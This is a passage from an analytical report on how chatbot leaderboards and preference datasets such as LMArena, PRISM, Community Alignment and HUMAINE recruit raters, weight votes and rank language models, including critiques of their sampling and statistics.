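Here *x* measures how much longer model *i*'s answer is than model *j*'s, and β measures how strongly voters prefer longer answers. The real formula has a term for each feature of style. If voters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, β accounts for that advantage and the two models get the same score. Arena uses the same method to remove the two biases it found in votes from direct chats.

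Adjusting scores for style can remove one effect of an unusual group of voters. If Arena's visitors like long answers more than the public does, models no longer gain an advantage from length. The adjustment does not correct for unusual tastes that the formula does not measure, such as a liking for technical detail or a dislike of cautious advice. It also does not replace the visitors' taste for length with the public's. The adjusted scores estimate which model would win if both wrote in the same style, but people choosing a chatbot will read answers in its actual style.

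LMArena has said that anonymous battles, changing prompts and rotating users reduce bias. Anonymity keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote, and new prompts make it harder for developers to prepare answers in advance. Rotating users limits the influence of any one person, but new users who come for the same reasons as the old ones will tend to share their tastes.

### Unequal testing of models

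The best-known criticism of Arena concerns its treatment of developers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) combined records of about two million battles covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Arena let some large developers test many unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants in one month before it released Llama 4. Picking the best score gives a developer an advantage even if all the variants are equally good, because every score is partly luck. With 1,000 votes per variant, a score is typically off by about 11 points. The highest score among 27 equally good variants would then be about 22 points too high on average, which is close to the current gap between first and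 tenth place.

Singh and colleagues also found that some models appeared far more often than others. On the busiest days, models from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit developer of open models. Over the whole period, Google received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models whose weights anyone can download together received 29.7%. Arena had also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

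Arena gives more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs, so showing some models more often than others does not in itself bias the scores. It does make the scores of rarely shown models less precise, and it gives the developers of frequently shown models more prompts and votes to learn from. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made of Arena-style prompts. A developer with plenty of Arena data can therefore fit a model to the tastes of Arena's visitors, and any difference between those visitors and the public then affects the model itself as well as its ranking.

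Retiring models causes a subtler problem, because a retired model keeps a score from old battles, on the prompts people were writing at the time. If prompts later become harder, as they did when Arena began to count direct chats, newer models' scores come from a different mix of tasks. The Bradley–Terry formula still puts old and new scores on one scale.

Arena's organisers rejected the charge of unfairness in April 2025. They argued that every developer was free to submit models for testing, so one that submitted more had not wronged the others, and that publishing scores for models nobody could use made no sense. They also disputed some of the figures. A year later, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* set out rules that meet some of the five recommendations by Singh and colleagues:

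| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena publishes the score of every public model it tests. Scores of unreleased models go only to the developer, who may withdraw a model early. |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | All developers may test several variants. The rules give no number. |
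| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | The rules contain no quota. Arena may retire a model that is unavailable, outdated, or both worse and dearer than its rivals. |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with extra battles for new and leading ones. |
| List every retired model | A public list records all models retired from battles. |

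Another rule reduces the benefit of a lucky private test. When a developer releases a model that it has already tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. The new votes reduce the effect of luck on the score, but they don't remove real differences between variants. If Meta tests 27 versions and releases the one that Arena's visitors like best, that version will keep winning on Arena, whether or not other people would have chosen it.

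Private tests take up a lot of the voters' time. Every battle must include at least one public model, but only 20% of battles have to be between two public models, so up to 80% may involve an unreleased one. Arena also has a commercial interest in these developers, because the customers of its paid evaluation service include companies whose models it ranks. The service reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

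### The case for volunteers

Still, many volunteers have a real reason to ask their question, which is hard to match in a recruited sample. Someone who needs to fix a spreadsheet will notice if the formula fails, while a paid participant who has invented a problem may judge the answer by how convincing it looks. Arena's decision to count direct chats strengthens this argument because it brings in more people who wanted the answer itself.

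The prompts are also new and varied. Chiang and colleagues used software to sort early prompts into 600 topics, from poetry to medical questions, and the largest topic made up only 1% of the total. A fixed set of test questions can leak into a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memorization. Developers can train on old Arena prompts too, but they cannot know which prompts people will submit next.

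If a paid comparison took five minutes at $10 an hour, 9.2 million of them would cost about $7.7 million before fees. Few organisers could pay that, and none of the studies of recruited participants covers anywhere near 427 models. Having so many votes also allows narrower comparisons. If expert prompts still made up 5.5% of the total in November 2026, they would account for about 500,000 votes, enough to rank many models on difficult questions alone.

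Arena's voters may suit some purposes. A company that sells a coding assistant, or charges by use, cares most about customers who use chatbots heavily, and Arena's visitors probably resemble those customers more than a sample matched to the census does. This is untested because Arena publishes no profile of its voters to compare with any product's customers. The argument is weaker for a ranking that the public reads as a list of the best chatbots for everybody. PRISM, which recruited people to resemble national populations, allows a comparison with Arena's rankings.

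### A leaderboard with user profiles

Scale AI, an American company that sells training data to AI developers, opened a rival leaderboard called SEAL Showdown in September 2025. Its votes come from the company's own network of contributors in more than 100 countries. They talk to models about whatever they like and can choose not to vote on a comparison. Because Scale has profiles of these contributors, it could offer rankings by age, education, profession, country and language at launch.

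This lets analysts test whether people over 50, or people without a degree, prefer different models, which they cannot do with Arena's data. They could also weight the votes to match a population on those traits. Scale has its own conflict of interest, since Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025 and makes models that such a leaderboard would rank.

The profiles do not change where the voters come from. A 60-year-old in Scale's network has signed up with a company that pays people for online work on AI, which most 60-year-olds have not done. Weighting by age would give this person's vote more influence without making it more typical of people that age.

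## Samples matched to national populations

Researchers can also choose a population first and then recruit people to match it. The best-known example for chatbots is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, 1,500 people filled in a questionnaire about themselves for the project. Of these, 1,396 went on to talk with 21 language models about subjects they chose and rate the answers on a sliding scale.

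Earlier preference datasets came from far fewer people than PRISM. Kirk and colleagues cite an early Anthropic dataset in which 28 people, all living in the United States, supplied more than 80% of the feedback, and an OpenAI dataset with 40 contributors. PRISM also links every rating to the person's age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education and country, so analysts can study how the ranking would change with different raters.

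### What the pool allowed

Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, seeking samples that matched the census in the United Kingdom and the United States, and a spread of people across the rest of the world. They accepted only fluent English speakers, and only people who lived in the country where they were born, so that expatriates would not stand in for locals. About 100,600 people in Prolific's pool met both criteria, and seven in ten of them were American or British.

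Kirk and colleagues split recruitment into 33 studies, nearly all for a single country, so that the larger national pools would not fill all the places. They divided the places to give world regions similar numbers of participants, and offered at most 100 in any country except the two with census samples. They also balanced men and women in 25 of the studies.

| Where | Studies | Eligible people | Recruited |
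|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 36,205 | 386 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 33,678 | 341 |
| Rest of Europe | 23 | 16,485 | 270 |
| South Africa | 1 | 6,584 | 88 |
| Canada | 1 | 3,031 | 54 |
| Mexico and Chile | 2 | 2,359 | 134 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 2 | 1,939 | 148 |
| Israel | 1 | 272 | 61 |
| Rest of Asia | 1 | 32 | 18 |

Quotas can only select from the people in the pool. All 6,584 of Prolific's eligible people in Africa lived in South Africa, so no quota could have produced a sample representative of the continent. Prolific had 32 eligible people in Asia outside Israel, and Kirk and colleagues recruited 18 of them, all living in Japan or South Korea. Nobody in PRISM lived in China, India, Nigeria or Brazil. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which reanalyses the data, describes the sample as more representative than many in this field but still made up of English-speaking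 crowdworkers, with little coverage of the Global South.

The screening also let some people through by mistake, because Prolific's records were sometimes wrong or out of date. Twelve percent of participants reported that they had been born in one country and lived in another, and Kirk and colleagues kept them. This matters for the regional results because the main analysis groups people by where they were born. Sixty participants were born in Asia outside the Middle East, but only 18 people in PRISM lived there, so at least 42 of the 60 lived somewhere else. In the African group, 91 of 118 people were born in South Africa.

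### Why the matched samples missed the census

For the two census samples, Kirk and colleagues bought Prolific's ready-made samples, which match a simplified census on age, gender and ethnicity. Each had 300 people, the minimum size. Neither sample quite matched recent census figures. The British one was fairly close, but had too many white people aged 55 to 64 and too few people aged 65 and over. The American one had too many white and middle-aged people, and too few in a combined "other" category made up largely of Hispanic people.

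One reason, according to Kirk and colleagues, is that Prolific matched the overall share for each trait but not the combinations of traits. Prolific's current quotas do cover combinations, so a study run today may avoid this problem. The other two reasons are that Prolific gives places that take too long to fill to other groups, and that the places for older people are the most likely to stay empty.

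The third reason was that attackers twice flooded the study's website with traffic, which interrupted people in the middle of the task. When their places timed out, Prolific gave the places to others with the same traits. Many of the original participants then came back and finished. Kirk and colleagues paid and kept everyone, so they ended up with 386 Americans and 341 Britons instead of 300 of each.

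They then tried to correct the samples by drawing 300 people per country in census proportions. They first excluded people who had not given their traits, people who were non-binary (a group not included in the census tables), and people who had not completed equal numbers of the study's three types of conversation. For each combination of age, gender and ethnicity, they drew the required number of people at random, or took everyone if there were not enough.

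| Stage | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Places ordered | 300 | 300 |
| People recruited | 386 | 341 |
| People with usable data | 297 | 283 |
| People left after rebalancing | 230 | 243 |

The rebalanced samples were closer to the census, but some groups were still off by up to about 7 percentage points. The British sample had too few people over 65, and the US sample had too many white people. Some gaps were impossible to close because matching the census required a fraction of a person (0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24) or people the data didn't include (Asian women aged 45 to 54).

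Rebalancing also discards participants, which makes the results less precise. For an even vote, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points with a sample of 386 and about 6.5 with a sample of 230. Simple weighting would have kept all the usable participants, but neither method can fill an empty cell. Kirk and colleagues point out that a smaller sample is also more likely to be unusual by chance in the traits nobody matched, such as politics, education and income.

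The samples were also not matched on experience with chatbots. In late 2023, 77.5% of PRISM's participants had used a language model directly, through a service such as ChatGPT. More than two years later, Pew found that about half of American adults used chatbots. The gap is large, though the two surveys asked different questions and PRISM's figure includes participants outside the United States.

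### How the ranking moved

PRISM's ranking is too old to use for choosing a chatbot, because it covers models such as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, which their makers have replaced several times since. It still shows how much a ranking can depend on the sample.

PRISM participants rated up to four answers from different models to each opening message. Four ratings yield six pairwise comparisons, and the dataset contains 42,306 comparisons in total. Kirk and colleagues put the cost of recruitment at about £14,850, or 35 pence per comparison. That is cheap, but six comparisons from one person on one subject provide less information than six from different people.

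Kirk and colleagues ranked the models with Pairwise Rank Centrality instead of the Bradley–Terry model. The calculation starts at any model, picks a rival at random, and moves to the rival with a probability equal to the rival's share of wins between the two. After many steps, each model's score is the share of time spent on it. They counted ratings within five points of each other as a tie. Other ways of combining the ratings produced similar rankings at the top and bottom of the table, but changed the order of the models in the middle.

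Before comparing groups, it helps to know how much the ranking changes when the group is random. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller samples from the 1,246 participants who had completed a balanced set of conversations:

| People in the sample | Comparisons | Comparisons per pair of models | People rating each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,246 | 35,320 | 168 | 791 |
| 500 | 14,167 | 67 | 317 |
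| 100 | 2,835 | 14 | 63 |
| 50 | 1,417 | 7 | 32 |
| 10 | 283 | 1 | 6 |

The 21 models form 210 pairs, so 100 people compared each pair only about 14 times, even though 100 is a respectable sample size for a human evaluation. A win rate from 14 comparisons has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. In random samples of 100 people, the top ten models had fairly similar chances of doing well.

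The ranking also changed when Kirk and colleagues looked at one region at a time. Compared with their overall ranks, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, Meta's Llama 7B fell seven among people born in Asia, and Mistral 7B, a small French model, rose seven among those born in Africa.

The Asian group had at most 60 people, and random groups of that size would also have changed the order of models in the middle of the ranking. Showing that region mattered would require comparing the seven-place fall with the falls in random groups of 60. The American result is based on many more people, but a shift of four places among 21 models may still reflect small differences in score.

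The ranking of models also depended on the subject of conversation. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial. Zephyr 7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, did well on controversial subjects and poorly when people could talk about anything. Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Differences between people cannot explain these changes in ranking, because the same people took part in all three kinds of conversation.

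### PRISM against Arena

Kirk and colleagues also compared their ranking with Arena's, using the 14 models that appeared in both datasets. For each pair of models, they drew 80 comparisons from PRISM and 80 from Arena, then ranked the models separately on each dataset's comparisons. They repeated this 1,000 times to see how much chance could affect the results. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena, and open models such as Zephyr did significantly better.

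It is tempting to conclude that a more representative group of people prefers different models. But the two projects differed in much more than their voters. About 61% of PRISM's conversations concerned values or controversies, while Arena had many requests for code and other practical tasks. Since Zephyr did better on controversial subjects even within PRISM, the choice of subjects could account for at least part of its rise. PRISM's participants were also paid, and Kirk and colleagues had instructed the models to keep their answers to 50 words, which removes much of the advantage of a model that writes good long answers. (Few models obeyed, and the average answer had 89 words.)

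Caution may also have lowered some models' scores. Other things being equal, answers in which a model refused to engage scored about 9 points lower on the 100-point scale, and answers with stock phrases about being an AI without opinions scored about 2 points lower. Both are more common in responses to controversial questions. However, the features of length, format and phrasing that Kirk and colleagues measured together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

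The comparison shows that two reasonable ways of collecting preferences can produce different rankings, but not how much of the difference comes from who the raters were. Researchers could test this directly by showing the same prompts and answers to Arena's visitors and to a matched sample.

### Choosing a model for everyone

To study the effect of acting on a ranking, Kirk and colleagues asked what happens if a small group picks one model and everyone has to use it. Training a new model on each group's feedback would have been ideal but expensive, so they let each group choose among the 21 existing models.

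Kirk and colleagues ran the experiment separately for the two census samples. In each round they drew a group of participants at random, found the model with the highest average rating in that group, and looked up how the wider sample had rated that model. Some groups had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole sample. Others had 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over. They then compared average satisfaction in the whole sample with satisfaction among the people excluded from the last three groups: those who were not men, those who were not white, and those under 45.

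Smaller groups were more likely to choose a worse model, as sampling theory predicts. Larger groups were at least as likely to reach any given level of satisfaction. If people's ratings of one model typically vary by 25 points, the average from the six people who rate it in a group of 10 will be off by about 10 points, and with 21 models to choose from, a mediocre one can easily score highest by chance. With 63 raters, the typical error falls to about 3 points.

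Sampling from only one group tended to leave people outside it less satisfied with the chosen model. Models chosen by 100 men satisfied the whole American sample less than models chosen by 100 people of all genders. Models chosen by 100 white people gave slightly higher average satisfaction across that sample than those chosen by 100 people of every ethnicity, but people who were not white were less satisfied. The average was probably higher because white people were the majority. Their favourite model usually raised the overall average, and 100 white people can identify it more reliably than a mixed group with fewer of them.

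An organiser who looked only at average satisfaction would therefore have judged the all-white panel a success. Reporting each group's satisfaction separately would reveal the problem, provided the sample has enough people in each group.

The results were similar in Britain, and also when Kirk and colleagues counted how often people chose a model instead of averaging their ratings. But the experiment has two important limits. The "whole population" was only PRISM's own participants, a few hundred per country, so any quirks of the sample affected both which model was chosen and how the success of that choice was measured. Participants also picked their own topics, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents them from separating differences in taste from differences in topic.

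They also found that no model was the top choice of a majority. When the four answers included one from the most popular model in the American sample, people rated it highest 45% of the time. Kirk and colleagues concluded that we should not expect one model to satisfy everyone.

This is probably true, but the 45% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Picking at random among four answers would give each model 25%. If the Bradley–Terry formula is extended to four options, a model that wins 45% of the time against three rivals as good as one another would beat any one of them in about 71% of pairwise votes. A clear favourite can therefore win less than half the votes because it has several competitors. The same person may also prefer different models on different subjects.

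Better evidence of disagreement comes from a few dozen cases in which different people happened to receive the same answer to the same message. Their ratings differed by 35 points on average, compared with about 6 when one person rated the same text twice. Some of the 35 points may reflect different ways of using the scale, since one person's 60 can be another's 80, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

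### Five countries and two samples

PRISM was almost entirely in English. The largest attempt to go beyond English is the Community Alignment dataset. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, collected it in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). They recruited two separate samples, which are easy to confuse because both cover these five countries.

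The first was a YouGov survey of 3,000 adults in each country. YouGov matched each sample to the national population by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race. The second was a group of 3,603 paid annotators, whom a data-labelling company hired at $28 to $90 an hour. They held the conversations and made the 233,319 comparisons in the dataset.

| Country | Survey | Annotators | Balanced subset of annotators | Language |
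|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,000 | 672 | 350 | English |
| France | 3,000 | 505 | 225 | French |
| Italy | 3,000 | 531 | 290 | Italian |
| Brazil | 3,000 | 703 | 575 | Portuguese |
| India | 3,000 | 1,192 | 775 | Hindi or English |

Zhang and colleagues asked the company to recruit annotators who matched each country's generative AI users, rather than its whole population, by age, gender and education. They used national figures only for ethnicity. The first wave of recruitment, in spring 2025, missed its targets by a wide margin. They ran a second wave in the autumn to recruit more people from the missing groups, then used an algorithm to select a balanced subset in each country.

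Zhang and colleagues report that the company could usually invite the right mix of people, but those who accepted were a different mix. In India, 69% of the annotators were men and 74% were under 35. People over 55 struggled with the software, and many needed help by video call, which led to late or unfinished work. Zhang and colleagues also removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks.

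The study also excluded people who didn't know English, even though two-thirds of the comparisons are in other languages. The instructions were in English, and annotators had to explain their choices in English so that the auditors could check them. This probably also made it harder to find people with less schooling. In India, 82% of all annotators had completed a post-secondary qualification, as had 74% of those in the balanced subset. Zhang and colleagues gave up on balancing education and warn readers not to treat the subsets as fully representative.

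The subsets come within 5 percentage points of their targets on age, gender and ethnicity, except that the shares of people over 55 in France and Italy are off by up to 10 points. But the targets are for AI users rather than the general population. Only 18% of the American subset is 55 or older, far below the share among American adults. A study of the American public's preferences would have to reweight the subset, though a study of chatbot users might not need to.

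Ethnicity was also hard to define consistently. Official statistics in France, Italy and India contain little or no data on it, so Zhang and colleagues used immigrant status in France, nationality in Italy, and the two main language families in India. A French citizen whose grandparents came from Algeria counts as a non-immigrant, so the French subset could match the national share of immigrants and still contain very few people from ethnic minorities.

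### Disagreement within countries

The YouGov survey was meant to find out how much people differ in the answers they want. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and had them professionally translated into each language. Each participant saw 20 of them. Every request came with four short answers: an ordinary one from Meta's Llama 3.3 and three that the researchers selected to express different values.

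For most requests, these values came from two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression. Each scale had one answer at each end and one in the middle. The secular answer scored 1, the middle answer 0.5 and the traditional answer 0, and a participant's position was their average score over all requests.

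In all five countries, people were spread widely around the middle of both scales, and the countries looked much alike. Knowing someone's country was therefore little help in predicting which answers they would choose. Inglehart and Welzel had found large differences between countries on the same scales, but they asked people about God, abortion and national pride. Requests for a wedding toast or a gift idea may not bring out those differences.

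Part of the spread within countries must be noise, and correcting for it would shrink the spread. About 14 of a participant's 20 requests concerned these two scales. If they were evenly divided, each position on a scale rests on about seven answers. Zhang and colleagues left out choices of the ordinary Llama answer, so the positions of people who often chose it rest on fewer. Someone who chose at random among the other three answers seven times would have a 25% chance of scoring below 0.3 or above 0.7, so a group of people choosing at random would also be spread around the middle.

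Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge the values in the responses. In English, nearly all the models' positions were secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people had positions in the region that the models covered. Noise affects this figure too, because each model's position is an average over all the requests and each person's is an average over only a few. Noise is less likely to explain the direction of the models' lean, since it would not push all 21 the same way. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

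### Why the answers had to differ

If participants can only choose between answers that express the same values, even a perfect sample of people cannot reveal that some would prefer answers with different values. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four answers are secular, religious participants will still choose one, and everybody will appear to agree.

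This often happens with the usual method, which is to ask a model for several independent answers to the same request. Only 15% of sets of four answers produced this way contained at least one with traditional values, and 30% contained at least one with survival values. When Zhang and colleagues instead told a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60% and 53%. They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely.

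They tested the effect on PRISM's own opening messages. GPT-4o simulated a voter who always preferred one kind of answer, such as the more traditional one, and they trained small and large versions of Llama on its choices. When GPT-4o chose among the original answers from PRISM's 21 models, one common training method produced a small Llama that GPT-4o judged more traditional than the untrained version in 56% of comparisons. When it chose among deliberately varied answers, the figure was 81%. PRISM had taken great care to recruit a varied group of people, but the models' answers were too alike to reveal some preferences.

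The solution makes the data less useful for ranking models. All the answers in Community Alignment came from Llama 3.3, most of them under an instruction that ordinary users would never give. The dataset can show what kinds of answer different people like, but not which company's chatbot they would choose. To learn that, an organiser has to collect the answers the chatbots actually give, even if they are all similar.

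At least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts. This would also help with rankings, because analysts can compare people on identical material, which PRISM rarely allowed.

### Reaching further countries

Several projects in 2026 tried to reach people whom PRISM could not, with mixed success. *PLURAL* (2026) tested a model adapted to different national values by showing people one answer from the adapted model and one from the unadapted model, then asking which they preferred without telling them which model had written which. Prolific now had enough participants in India, Brazil and Japan, but still too few in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so there are no results for those two countries. People preferred the adapted model's answer in an estimated 72% of comparisons in India and 71% in Japan. The estimate for Brazil was 58%, which chance could explain.

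Other recruitment companies have different gaps. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) recruited participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a marketplace for small online jobs. The study collected people's past ChatGPT conversations rather than votes between models, but it shows that a paid study can reach four large countries where none of PRISM's participants lived. It set no quotas, and men made up 77% of the Indian participants and 76% of the Pakistani ones, while women made up 55% of the Brazilian ones. Many participants were college students. Comparing India with Brazil in these data would partly mean comparing men with women, unless the analysts adjusted for gender.

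*compar:IA* (2026) describes a public arena that the French government runs to collect prompts and preferences in French. Its organisers plan to add other European languages and collect tens of thousands of votes in each. Like Arena, it relies on whoever visits, though it may later invite visitors to share a few details about themselves, such as their familiarity with AI.

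## Recruiting and weighting by demographic group in HUMAINE

PRISM had too few people to give each demographic group a reliable ranking. Petrova and colleagues therefore designed HUMAINE to recruit enough people from every group they wanted to compare. They had Americans and Britons judge 28 language models, then used population figures to combine the groups' preferences into one ranking. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28. That probability depends on choices about whom to recruit and how to weight their preferences.

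### Twenty-two overlapping groups

The study had six groups by age, eight by ethnicity and eight by political party:

| Trait | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–34, 35–54, 55 and over | 18–34, 35–54, 55 and over |
| Ethnicity | White, African American, Hispanic, Asian | White, Black, Asian, Other |
| Party | Democrat, Republican, Independent | Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green, Reform UK |

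According to *HUMAINE* (2025), the post that launched the project, the project aimed to recruit about 1,000 participants for each group. A group that makes up 4% of the population would then supply as many votes as one that makes up 80%.

The 22 demographic groups in HUMAINE overlap. A 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat, for example, belongs to three of them and could take part once for each. Petrova and colleagues call the groups strata, but in ordinary stratified sampling every person belongs to exactly one stratum, so analysts can weight each stratum by its share of the population and add up the results. Doing the same with HUMAINE's groups would count people in several groups more than once.

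The overlap also means that each target controlled only one trait. A place reserved for a Black participant in Britain could go to someone of any age or party, so if Prolific's Black participants are mostly young, those in the sample will be too. Comparing Black and white participants directly would then partly compare young people with old. The statistical model can separate the effects of race and age only if the sample contains enough older Black people and younger white people.

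Overlapping groups produce a less lopsided sample than separate ones would. If a study recruited only four British ethnic groups of equal size, its sample would be 25% white. HUMAINE also recruited eight British groups by age or party. If 80% of the people in those groups were white, the whole British sample would be about 62% white. The results for Britain as a whole therefore lose less precision than they would with four equal ethnic groups.

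Britain had twelve groups and the United States had ten. With groups of equal size, Britain supplies 55% of the comparisons, although it has about a fifth as many adults as the United States.

### Choosing pairs and paying participants

Twenty-eight models form 378 possible pairs, so a group that makes 1,000 comparisons averages fewer than three per pair. Petrova and colleagues tried to get more information from these comparisons with a method based on TrueSkill, a rating system Microsoft developed for matching players in online games.

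TrueSkill keeps an estimate of each model's skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. A win raises the winner's estimate and lowers the loser's, and an unexpected win changes them more than an expected one. The uncertainty usually shrinks as results come in. The program then favours pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict, so most opponents are similar in strength. A new model starts with high uncertainty, so it gets many comparisons early on.

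Each of the 22 groups had its own tournament, with its own estimates. If younger Americans like a model that older Americans dislike, the model will face strong opponents in one tournament and weak ones in the other. Its raw win rate could be similar in both, so win rates are a poor way to compare groups. Petrova and colleagues used the tournaments only to collect votes. To rank the models, they pooled all the comparisons and fitted a single statistical model that accounts for each opponent's strength.

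Participants earned £9 an hour, the rate Prolific recommends to researchers. Britain's minimum wage for adults was £12.21 an hour in 2025, but it does not apply to this kind of casual online work. The task typically took about 15 minutes, so participants earned about £2.25 per comparison. Someone who qualified for three groups could do the task three times, for full pay each time, and could return for later rounds of data collection with new pairs of models.

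### People or participations?

Petrova and colleagues report 23,404 participants, but people could take part more than once, so this could be the number of people or the number of times someone took part. They also report 119,890 judgements. Participants answered five questions about each pair of models, so the judgements come from 23,978 comparisons.

If 23,404 is the number of people, at least 22,830 of them (98%) must have made just one comparison, because there are only 574 more comparisons than participants. That would be surprising in a study that paid people to come back.

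Later figures make it even less likely. *Prolific in 2025* (Sinha, 2025) reported nearly 27,000 evaluators in December 2025. Six months later, Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reported 23,707 people, even though the study had kept growing.

| Source | "Participants", "evaluators" or "people" | Comparisons | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HUMAINE*, September 2025 | over 20,000 | 21,352 | 27 |
| Petrova and colleagues, earlier abstract | 21,352 | not given | 27 |
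| Petrova and colleagues, final paper | 23,404 | 23,978 | 28 |
| Sinha, December 2025 | nearly 27,000 | over 100,000, probably counting each question separately | 29 |
| Prolific, June 2026 | 23,707 | 50,769, without ties | 51 |

The final paper's 23,404 is probably a count of participations, or something very close to one. The best evidence is in the first two rows, where the launch post describes 21,352 as the number of complete sets of feedback and the earlier abstract gives the same figure as the number of participants.

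By June 2026, HUMAINE had an average of 2.1 votes with a winner per person. At that rate, the paper's data would have come from about 10,000 people. The real number is probably higher, because people had less time to return before the paper's data was collected. The paper's comparisons still probably came from far fewer than 23,404 people, though HUMAINE was several times the size of PRISM.

The paper's figures for individual groups have a similar problem. Petrova and colleagues report 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons per group. If these figures count each comparison once, in the tournament where it took place, the 22 groups would have at least 40,656 comparisons, far more than the total. If they count every comparison made by people with the relevant trait, the six age groups should add up to about 23,978, since every adult falls into one of them, but at no more than 2,636 each they reach at most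 15,816.

The range does fit if it refers to conversations rather than comparisons. Each comparison involved two conversations, one with each model, so there were 47,956 conversations, or an average of 2,180 per tournament. On this reading, each tournament had between 924 and 1,318 comparisons, close to the target of 1,000. The difference affects how precise a group's ranking is, because halving the number of comparisons widens the margin of error by about 40%.

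### A skill score and three adjustments

The Bradley–Terry formula gives each language model a single score for all participants. Petrova and colleagues extended it to let a model's score differ between demographic groups and to allow ties.

Every language model has a baseline skill, θ, for each of the five questions. The skills for a question add up to zero, so an average model has a skill of 0. Each model also has an adjustment, *u*, for each of the 22 groups. The adjustment is positive if the group likes the model more than other groups do, and negative if the group likes it less. For a particular participant, model *i*'s total adjustment is

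$$\Delta u_i = u_i^{\text{age}} + u_i^{\text{ethnicity}} + u_i^{\text{party}}$$

and its lead over model *j* is

$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(\Delta u_i - \Delta u_j)$$

The factor 1/√3, or about 0.58, keeps the sum of the three adjustments from typically being larger than a single adjustment. If three unrelated adjustments are each typically 0.1 in size, their sum is typically 0.1 × √3, because they partly cancel out. Dividing by √3 brings the sum back to 0.1.

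If a participant's party is unknown, the party adjustment is zero. This treats the participant as average among the parties, because the adjustments for each trait are centred on zero. A participant with two labels for the same trait, such as two ethnic groups, gets the average of the two adjustments.

There is no separate term for country, so only the adjustments for American age groups, ethnic groups and political parties can reflect a model's general popularity with Americans.

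The lead then determines the chances of each result:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu} \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}$$

The chance that *j* wins has e<sup>−η</sup> on top. This way of handling ties comes from the statistician Roger Davidson, who published it in 1970. The parameter ν measures how readily people call a tie on a given question. If 10% of votes between equal models are ties, ν is 0.22, and the formula gives these results:

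| Lead of the first model | First wins | Tie | Second wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| 0.125 | 51% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| 1 | 82% | 7% | 11% |

A lead on this scale is equivalent to a lead twice as large on the ordinary Bradley–Terry scale. Excluding ties, a lead of 1 gives the stronger model 88% of the votes, compared with 73% on the ordinary scale.

Ties were rare when participants chose an overall winner but made up 65% of answers about trust, ethics and safety. Those answers require a much larger ν, about 3.7 if the models are equal. Petrova and colleagues found that older people called more ties, but ν is the same for every group, so the formula can account for the extra ties only by treating the models as slightly more equal for older people. The resulting error should be small, because the tie rate in the table hardly changes until one model is well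 ahead.

### Pulling small differences towards zero

For each question, the statistical model estimates 616 adjustments, one for each pairing of the 28 models and 22 groups. Many would look large by chance if estimated directly from the votes. Petrova and colleagues used partial pooling to shrink them, with a separate setting for each trait that controls how large that trait's adjustments can be.

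For age, model *i*'s adjustment in group *g* is

$$u_{i,g} = \tau\,(r_{i,g} - \bar{r}_i)$$

Here *r* is a raw adjustment, which starts from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Subtracting the model's average across the groups centres the adjustments on zero, and the multiplier τ then sets their size. Ethnicity and party have their own values of τ, and every τ can differ between the five questions.

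This is a Bayesian analysis, so the analysts start with a prior, which describes how plausible different values are before they see the data, and then use the data to update it. For τ, Petrova and colleagues chose an exponential prior with a rate of 12. Under this prior, the most plausible value is zero, the average is 1/12 (about 0.083), and the chance of a value above 0.25 is about 5%.

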